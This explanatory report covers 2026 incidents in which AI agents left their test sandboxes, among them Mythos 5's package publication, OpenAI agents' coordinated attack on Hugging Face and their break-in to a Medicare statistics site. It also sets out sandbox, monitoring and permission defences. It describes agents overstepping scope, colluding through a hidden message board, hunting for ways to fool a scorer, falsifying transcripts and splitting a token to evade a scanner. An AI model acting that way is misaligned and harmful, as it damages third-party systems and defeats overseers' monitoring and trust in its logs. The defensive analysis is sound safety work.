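A sandbox has to keep a program from taking over the computer it runs on and from contacting other computers. In these tests, every reported failure was of the second kind. Irregular stressed, for example, that Meta's case involved no sandbox escape.

Every operating system provides some process isolation, giving each running program, or process, its own area of memory. The system's core, the kernel, checks each request to open a file or use a device against the permissions of the account that started the program. These checks offer little protection against an agent that obtains an administrator's password, because an administrator's programs pass nearly all of them.

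A container gives a group of processes a private view of the computer. An agent inside it sees only its own files, running programs and network connections. Containers start almost instantly and use few resources, which suits a firm that runs thousands of tests. However, all the containers on a computer share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program in one container reach the others.

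A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. An agent that took over its virtual machine's kernel would still need to exploit another flaw, in the hypervisor, to get out. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory than containers, but they are safer for testing a model's hacking skill. Testers can also run containers inside a virtual machine.

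Containers and virtual machines do not block internet access by themselves. A virtual machine with a working connection can load a website just as a laptop can. Testers therefore need network separation, which puts the test machines on their own network with no route to any other.

The system that looks up names also needs to be separated. When a program asks for a company's website, a name server translates the name into a numerical address. A sealed test should use a private name server that lists only the fictional names. If the request goes to the public system instead, and somebody has registered the made-up name, the program receives a real company's address. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".test" and ".example", that nobody can register. Using one of these endings for a fictional company prevents a clash with a real one, though a model may infer from the ending that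 it is in a test.

Complete separation is often impractical because the model usually runs on its developer's servers and must exchange text with the software in the sandbox. Irregular also argues that some exercises need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Egress control restricts these connections, either by blocking a list of forbidden addresses and allowing all others (allow by default) or by allowing only a list of necessary addresses (deny by default).

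Denying addresses by default is much safer for a test of hacking skill than allowing them by default, even when both lists are made with the same care. If the operator forgets to allow a necessary address, the test breaks and somebody fixes the list. But when addresses are allowed by default, the test still runs normally if the operator forgets to block a dangerous one, so nobody has a reason to check the list.

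As with Ana's mail server, permission to connect still covers a whole destination, not just the intended operation. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this gap in its technical documentation. An agent that may contact a public software library to download code may also be able to upload code there, and such an upload caused the harm in the PyPI incident. A read-only copy of the library inside the test network would remove the problem.

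Finally, testers can check the environment before each test. A short program on every machine, including the practice targets, tries to reach an outside server that the testers own. The test starts only if every attempt fails. Another program checks the public system to see whether anyone has registered each fictional name. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating all internet paths would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

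### A test that was offline only on paper

Suppose a testing firm invents a haulage company, Norvale Freight, and builds three virtual machines. One is for the agent, one simulates Norvale's mail server and one holds the database with the flag. In the prompt, the firm tells the agent that it has no internet access, but doesn't list the systems it may attack.

While building the test, an engineer connects the mail server to the internet to install updates and forgets to disconnect it. The engineer then tries to load a website from the agent's machine, gets an error and records the test as offline. Three months later, a real haulier registers the name Norvale. When the practice database crashes during a night run, the agent searches for it elsewhere and finds the real Norvale through the mail server.

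| Layer | Condition in the example | Could it have prevented the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | Sound | No, since the agent had no need to break out |
| Network separation | One machine had a route out | Yes |
| Egress control | Allowed by default | Yes, if it had denied by default |
| Check before the test | Covered one machine, once | Yes, if it had covered every machine before each run |
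| Live monitoring | No alert for outside addresses | Perhaps, if somebody had acted on the first alert |
| Written scope in the prompt | Missing | Perhaps, depending on the model |

Egress control should have stopped the agent. A rule at the edge of the whole test network that denied outbound traffic by default would have blocked it despite the forgotten connection, the new registration and the crash. The engineer's check before the test should have revealed that no such rule was in place. The real incidents involved similar factors. Opus 4.7's involved a name clash, and the research model's involved a practice target that shut down automatically after 24 hours.

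Irregular says live monitoring is hard. The logs of a hacking test are full of hacking, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything. The firm says the incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, reading 1,000 complete transcripts would give less than a 10% chance of finding one. But Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, and a series of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

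But a monitor can check where traffic is going without judging whether an action looks like an attack. In a test that should be offline, any connection to an outside address is a fault. If the test allows some internet access, any connection to an address that isn't on the allowed list is a fault. The difficulty Irregular describes is real for attacks inside the permitted area, but it doesn't explain why no alarm was raised when traffic left that area.

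### Misconfiguration, or a choice by the model?

The developers first attributed these breaches to misconfiguration. In July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Google said that Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment, and *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) likewise attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration by the testing partner.

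There is good evidence for this view. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into something, but none listed which systems were in scope. Irregular notes that the instructions for the exercise with the name clash did give the internal addresses where the model would find its target, but giving a starting address does not forbid the model from going elsewhere. Practice networks also contain realistic details on purpose, so a realistic target is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. Nobody disputes that keeping the tests offline, as intended, would have prevented the breaches.

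"Misconfiguration" is still a vague diagnosis. Irregular attributes the name clash to human oversight, but also writes that the real domain was not widely known and that new domains appear all the time. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said these explanations imply three different causes: a faulty process, an unavoidable limit and bad timing. Checking names again before each run would fix only the bad timing. Irregular also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic's first three incidents each came from a different one. Woodward's broader complaint was that outsiders could not test anything in Irregular's post. The Record also faulted the post for not saying whether the victims had been told, though Irregular wrote in the published text that they had.

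Critics of the misconfiguration account argue that the models attacked systems they could have recognised as real. Much of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which in September withdrew its July interpretation. It now concludes that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased, because they read evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

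The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. During the incident, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. The original model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So it could tell real systems from simulated ones, but seldom did so during the task. Some of its steps, such as looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, should have made it doubt that it was in a simulation.

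Anthropic also edited what the model had just seen and re-ran it from the point just before it committed to publishing the package. When the edits added stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with actions outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of runs either way, so a false belief about the setting can't be the whole explanation for what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet made the model abandon its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

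In July, Anthropic thought a prompt with a clear scope would probably have prevented the incidents. In a further experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when there were three steps in between. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in the original run, so an instruction at the top of the prompt might have lost its effect. However, these reminders came after the model had already gone off course, and a limit stated from the beginning could work better.

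The evidence on the other two models is more mixed. Opus 4.7 realised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and hardly ever questioned this. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearly stated scope might well have been enough to keep it from attacking the company.

Anthropic's research model was the one that stopped, and in July the company took this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from the moment it identified a real company's name, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs, so the good outcome may have been luck. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model a command for ending a task it could no longer complete, with no penalty for using it. In every run, the model ended the task within four steps of losing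 its practice target. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to abandon its task before it broke in. Test designers could therefore reduce the risk with little effort by giving models a way to quit.

These experiments are limited because Anthropic was studying its own models, used other AI models to grade many of the results, and had a Claude model imitate the outside systems in some of the re-runs. Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal states, but found only weak evidence that the models' stated beliefs were insincere. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

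Newer models behave better, though how much better depends on the test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack. Siren, a later evaluation that it released on 24 November, partly tests this. Exame reports that six Claude models received routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful resources outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 misused those resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 did so in between 0.6% and 1.6%. The models ran without the safeguards of released products,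 so the figures don't estimate everyday risk, but they show that Mythos 5 would overstep a boundary without being asked to hack. The low rates for the newest models are encouraging, but a developer still could not rely on them in place of a closed network, because even a 1% rate would produce many violations over a very large number of tasks.

Misconfiguration was only part of the cause. Closing the network would not help with tests that need internet access or agents that customers use on the open web. In those cases, safety depends more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring, but the same biased reasoning can also mislead some monitors. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's references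 to a simulation led the monitor to find no real harm.

Google's account of Gemini rests on much the same kind of evidence that Anthropic had in July, namely that the model mistook its targets for part of the test and stopped once it recognised they were real. Gemini may have behaved well, but the research model also appeared to until Anthropic re-ran the decisive moment, and Google's published statements mention no such experiment. A developer that treats a breach as a supplier's configuration error may, as Google did, see no reason to tell the public. That label should not affect whether a breach counts under the Accord's access clause, since neither the developers nor the owners of the real systems had intended the access.

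## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's test environment had no open connection to the internet, so the agents running in it had to make one before they could reach anyone else's systems. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who had done it. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. Two long reports followed on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by outside investigators.

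OpenAI had logs of nearly everything the agents did and of the reasoning they wrote as they worked. It still learned of the attack days after Hugging Face did, mainly because nobody was reading the most revealing logs and because staff who saw early signs let the tests continue.

### Two months of warnings

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get online through an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, an agent in another run that was also missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By late May they had a working message board and, through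 the same server, a way onto the internet.

These agents were meant to work alone, but OpenAI trains some models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this training also led agents without the tool to cooperate. Training had also rewarded agents for getting round obstacles. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social network, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received its reward.

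The attack began with a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking, as Anthropic had in its own tests.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw both |
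| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym test | An alert went off; responders found the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software server until it failed | Found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Built a new board, got back online and found working Hugging Face logins | No response reported |
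| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 17 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own network again | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of a group of research servers | An alert went off; staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act seems more serious, because two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know the board existed or understand why the messages mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, closed the hole they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

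Rebuilding the server also erased the board, but agents had made another by the next day. Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the original board was in use, so erasing the messages did not remove the habit from the model.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, collected passwords and keys for several internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server process to administrator-level control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The harm to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test.

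The attack had already faded when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many of them, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the attack, so it can't have stopped them in response.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) checks part of OpenAI's account. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

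The investigators had a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period.

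METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first described the internal model as more capable and awaiting release. In August OpenAI said the model was a research prototype similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that it had never intended to release it.

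The amount of text limited what three people could verify. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take one person roughly 100 hours to read. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out.

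OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR also acknowledges that it knew its report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

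The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. METR's counts and its findings about the agents' reasoning therefore have some independent support, but the history of missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI had key findings validated by the security company CrowdStrike, which was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The news site The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the results.

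### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that they had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. The first explanation of the attack, however, was that they were trying to cheat by finding the answers. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

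The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that this cheat would not be enough. They expected the scorer, the software that marks the test, to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained without using the intended flaw. So they began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked.

METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives are often hard to separate.

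OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver, though it also discusses the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. The difference in emphasis affects the remedy. A developer can keep answers out of reach of agents that are looking for them, but agents trying to find out how their work will be judged may attack any system that could contain that information.

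The scorer that the agents were guarding against did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have passed without accessing Hugging Face's systems.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, which made the agents try harder to find a way round them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. OpenAI had given them very large reasoning budgets and no easy way to give up. A quit command, which worked well with Anthropic's research model, might have kept many of them off the board.

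OpenAI's prompts clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw, whereas the prompts in Anthropic's tests set no clear limit. In a small sample of transcripts, METR found that OpenAI's agents often recognised that they were going beyond this instruction. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to continue.

A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but a third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). No agent told a human what was happening, and METR's search found three to six that had considered doing so.

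The agents' influence on one another also made instructions from OpenAI less effective. One agent with a large remaining budget sent roughly 10% of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the group. OpenAI reports that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

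OpenAI argues that its products are safer than these tests suggest. In preliminary experiments, models attacked out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's coding product as they did in an ordinary research setup. OpenAI ran these experiments after the incident, on its own models, and the product's software and instructions don't protect anyone from research models that run without them.

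### What OpenAI recorded, and who read it

Monitoring starts with a log of each action and its result. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the intrusion, and its staff used AI models to reconstruct the attack from them in hours instead of days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked their requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on the company's own computers.

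A log is useful only if the agent can't alter it. OpenAI's agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained results falsified this way. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reports that the attempts to falsify actions that it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use. Those logs may be separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither organization explains how to reconcile the two findings.

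Companies use automated review because no team could read every log. A program checks each action against fixed rules, or an AI model judges whether it looks wrong. OpenAI's security software checked for signs of an ordinary intruder, such as network scans and unusual use of accounts. Its alerts on 27 June and 19 July were both correct.

Reviewers can also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. An action log might show an agent downloading a file, while the reasoning may show that it wants the file to cheat. Reading the reasoning would have been especially useful here because the agents tried to disguise their actions but wrote openly about doing so. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning.

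Before the attack, OpenAI used AI models to review the reasoning of some agents, mostly those its staff used for programming, but it did not review all its training runs and tests this way. When it reviewed old training runs after the attack, it found that the research model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks and shared data with other agents as training went on. Reviewing these records earlier could have revealed the problem before the model took ExploitGym.

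OpenAI claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had discussed their plans at length by then. But the company made the claim after studying this attack closely, and it has not published how often the system raises false alarms. A similar system could also do worse with other models, as one of Anthropic's monitors would have done with Mythos 5. OpenAI has found that written reasoning became a less reliable signal in GPT-6 Astra, its next major model.

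Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did because it was monitoring the targeted systems. It used AI models to separate real warnings from routine ones, and noticed the intrusion when it connected several warnings. OpenAI had to distinguish its agents' hacking of a real company from the hacking it had asked them to do in the tests.

OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack through an alert triggered by their later attack on OpenAI's own network. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network after 13 July, OpenAI might have first learned of its role from Hugging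 Face.

OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, though US authorities have since opened investigations.

### Nine real alarms among a thousand false ones

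Even if a monitor reviews every action, people may not notice a violation. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of which are violations, and its monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. It will flag 9 violations and about 1,000 harmless actions, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms will be real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking a day's alarms will take about 84 hours, which is more than ten people can do in a normal working day.

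This is called the base-rate problem because it arises from how rare violations are. Catching all 10 violations instead of 9 would hardly help. Reducing the rate of false flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would help far more, leaving 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, but such a low rate is hard to achieve in a hacking test.

Ranking lets people check the most serious and most certain alarms first. If eight of the nine real alarms were among the top 50, one reviewer could find them in about four hours. The ninth might go unread, and the method depends on how well the monitor rates seriousness. Ranking also wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when people investigated the alert, found the cause and let the test continue.

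Grouping combines alarms that may belong to the same event. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, and one run contains all 10 violations. If the company reviews only runs with at least three alarms, the bad run will almost certainly qualify. If false alarms occur independently, only one or two harmless runs will also qualify, so reviewers will have two or three runs to read instead of about 1,000 separate alarms. In practice there would be more runs to read, because a harmless run that does something unusual may do it repeatedly.

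The grouping has to match the way agents misbehave. A threshold of three flags per run would miss all ten violations if each occurred in a different run. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked in separate sandboxes, so a reviewer reading one run at a time would have seen only fragments of the plan. Grouping by destination would have shown many supposedly offline agents trying to reach the same company, but the picture would have been incomplete because the agents sent some of their traffic through other services.

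An automatic stop halts a run without waiting for a reviewer. If every flag in the example triggered one, the company would interrupt about 950 of its 10,000 runs each day, and staff would probably switch the system off. Stopping only runs with three or more flags would interrupt two or three a day. Some signals are reliable enough to justify a stop on their own, such as an outside connection from a test that should be offline. A mistaken stop also does much less harm in a test, which the company can run again, than partway through a customer's purchase.

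### Five and a half hours to stop a test

Automatic stops are valuable mainly because agents act quickly. On 10 July, agents shared 14 working Hugging Face logins on their message board. The first confidential data leaked from Hugging Face's servers about 19 hours later, which would have given a reviewer plenty of time to intervene. But the agents posted the company's internal credentials on the board only 26 minutes after that leak.

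OpenAI responded far more slowly on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring software itself, and took control of one of the machines their sandbox ran on. OpenAI did not fully block new ExploitGym runs until the next day, and on 29 July it was still finding and shutting down a version from the research model's family. It is now building a tool to halt all runs of a particular kind at once, which suggests it had no adequate tool for this in July.

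OpenAI paused some training after the attack and also changed its rules for on-call staff. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts should reach somebody at any hour. Staff may end the experiment at once, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answered. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since made a similar change so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day.

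On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced the alert to agents misusing the software server, but let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false.

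## OpenAI's agents on government websites: the Australian Medicare case

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its older training and test records for other organisations its models had affected. In August it found that a model had broken into a Services Australia website in June while looking up a statistic. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

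Nobody had asked OpenAI's model to hack anything, whereas in the incidents at Hugging Face and in the other developers' security tests, people had told the models to hack a practice target. Anthropic considers such behaviour by Claude unlikely when nobody requests an attack, but the Medicare case is a reason to be cautious about applying that view to other models. However, OpenAI's model was experimental and did not have all the safeguards of the company's products.

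### A question about skin medicines

The agent had to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it gives its models many research questions like this so that they learn to find and interpret public information. The company expected the model to use published statistics.

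The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). Researchers use the site to look up totals, such as spending by region. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that the site repeatedly blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks".

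OpenAI later told the agency that its model had found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Such a page should treat whatever a visitor sends, such as a choice of year or region, as data. If a flaw makes the server treat some of that data as a command, the visitor can run programs on it. The model used this access to read source code and technical information while still searching for the figure on skin medicines.

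OpenAI's account of what the model took has changed. In an email on 10 September, it reported that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The statement of 28 September again reports no access to individual patient or client records, but lists credentials among what the model retrieved. A stolen credential can let an intruder back in after the owner has repaired the original flaw, so the agency needed to know early that credentials had been taken. But a ministerial briefing on 18 September repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials.

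The claim that no personal data was involved is plausible, because the website provides totals and Albanese described it as non-sensitive. But much of the published evidence comes from OpenAI's own review, and OpenAI has changed its account of the credentials, so independent confirmation would be useful. The Australian Signals Directorate has been helping with a forensic investigation.

### Other government websites

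OpenAI's agents also used other government websites in Australia and the United States in ways that OpenAI had not intended. The cases differ greatly in seriousness:

| Website | How the agents tried to get data | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics | Made the server run commands | Internal files, credentials and totals |
| New South Wales parks service, fire history | Sent specially written queries | Fire statistics not available to the public through the service |
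| Victorian health reporting system | Used an access key that somebody had left exposed | Settings and survey totals |
| New South Wales crime map | Used credentials that the public tool gives to browsers | Settings, operational logs and website metadata |
| US Census Bureau | Used a developer's credentials found online | Public data |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Used outside download services; also tried to bypass access controls | Apparently only public statistics |
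| US Securities and Exchange Commission, two sites | Accessed public information | Public information |
| US Department of Education, civil rights office | Attempted a basic hack | Nothing |

Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* is the source for the Census case. The evidence for the last case comes from Transluce, a research lab that found traces of agents on the open web. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that, according to Transluce, these agents appeared to come from OpenAI. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five US states, but it could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI. The agents sometimes violated the sites' explicit usage policies.

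Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, initially called the agents' visits to the health institute, the crime map and the Victorian health department "entirely normal". That is hard to accept, because OpenAI itself reports attempts to bypass the institute's access controls, and Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* cites a report by Australia's public broadcaster that hundreds of agents tried different tactics there over almost a week. Marles was right, however, that the known harm was small.

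By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' behaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI says a notification doesn't necessarily mean there was a security incident, so the number of break-ins may be lower. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems and found none.

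### A public post that should have stayed internal

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different model, built to work on its own for very long periods. During an internal test, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the model followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

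The sandbox should have prevented the post by blocking outside access. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then published its work on GitHub. The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried to post there, but not why it broke out of the sandbox to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

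In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran the test. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, which its program rejoined when it ran. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model after these incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. If other software enforces a limit, the limit still applies when the model has forgotten the instruction.

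### How permission limits work

A health economist might ask an agent to update a spreadsheet of medicine spending every Monday. The agent would need to read three statistics websites and change one file in a shared folder. It wouldn't need access to her email or other files, or the ability to share anything with outsiders.

Under least privilege, she would give the agent a scoped credential instead of her own password. This credential is a token that permits only reading the folder and changing one spreadsheet. The agent can't add permissions because the server that issues the token either signs it or keeps the list of permissions itself. If the agent tries to open another folder, the file service checks the request against the list and refuses it.

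The token should also expire, perhaps after an hour, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. A task that takes all day will need new tokens, and at each renewal the software can check that the economist still wants the agent to have access. But a long task can fail halfway through if a renewal fails.

Separating read from write access limits the damage an agent can do by mistake. An agent that can only read a folder can't delete or overwrite anything in it. But an agent that can read a confidential file and also send messages can still leak the file's contents.

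The economist's software can also limit the agent to a list of permitted websites, here the three with statistics, and give it no tool for sending email. It can require human approval for consequential steps, such as publishing the spreadsheet. It should show her exactly what the agent will publish, and require new approval if the agent changes anything after she approves it.

In OpenAI's tests of its new safeguards, a limit on one model's access appears to have worked. The long-running model found that a resource was missing and began logging in to other machines for no good reason. It got into several that belonged to the employee it was working for but failed to get into other employees' machines, most likely because its credentials didn't cover them. The model still exceeded its task, which had nothing to do with the employee's other machines. A narrower credential would have kept it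 out of those too.

### Where permission limits stop working

These limits work best when the agent's user and developer control the access that it needs. In the government cases, the agents got in through flaws or credentials that belonged to somebody else. The table considers whether each kind of limit could have prevented three of the incidents:

| Limit | Medicare website | Census data | GitHub post |
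|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expiring credential for the agent | No, it needed no login | No, it used somebody else's | Yes, if OpenAI had supplied the login it used |
| List of permitted websites | No, the site would belong on the list | No, for the same reason | OpenAI blocked outside access, but the model got round the block |
| Read-only access | Doubtful | No, it was only reading | Yes, if GitHub enforced it |
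| Human approval | Yes, if the reviewer recognised the command | Yes, if the reviewer asked about the credentials | Yes, if the model couldn't bypass it |

Read-only access is doubtful in the Medicare case because enforcing it requires distinguishing reads from writes. The economist's file service can do this reliably because it carries out the operation itself. A filter on the agent's side can inspect only the request to a public page. If that request contains a hidden command, the filter may let it through as an ordinary search for statistics, and the server may then create a file.

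In the Census case, the agent would have failed if the developer's credentials had expired before it found them. Limiting the agent's own credentials would not have helped. Website owners therefore need to follow least privilege too, and can't rely on visitors' agents to do it.

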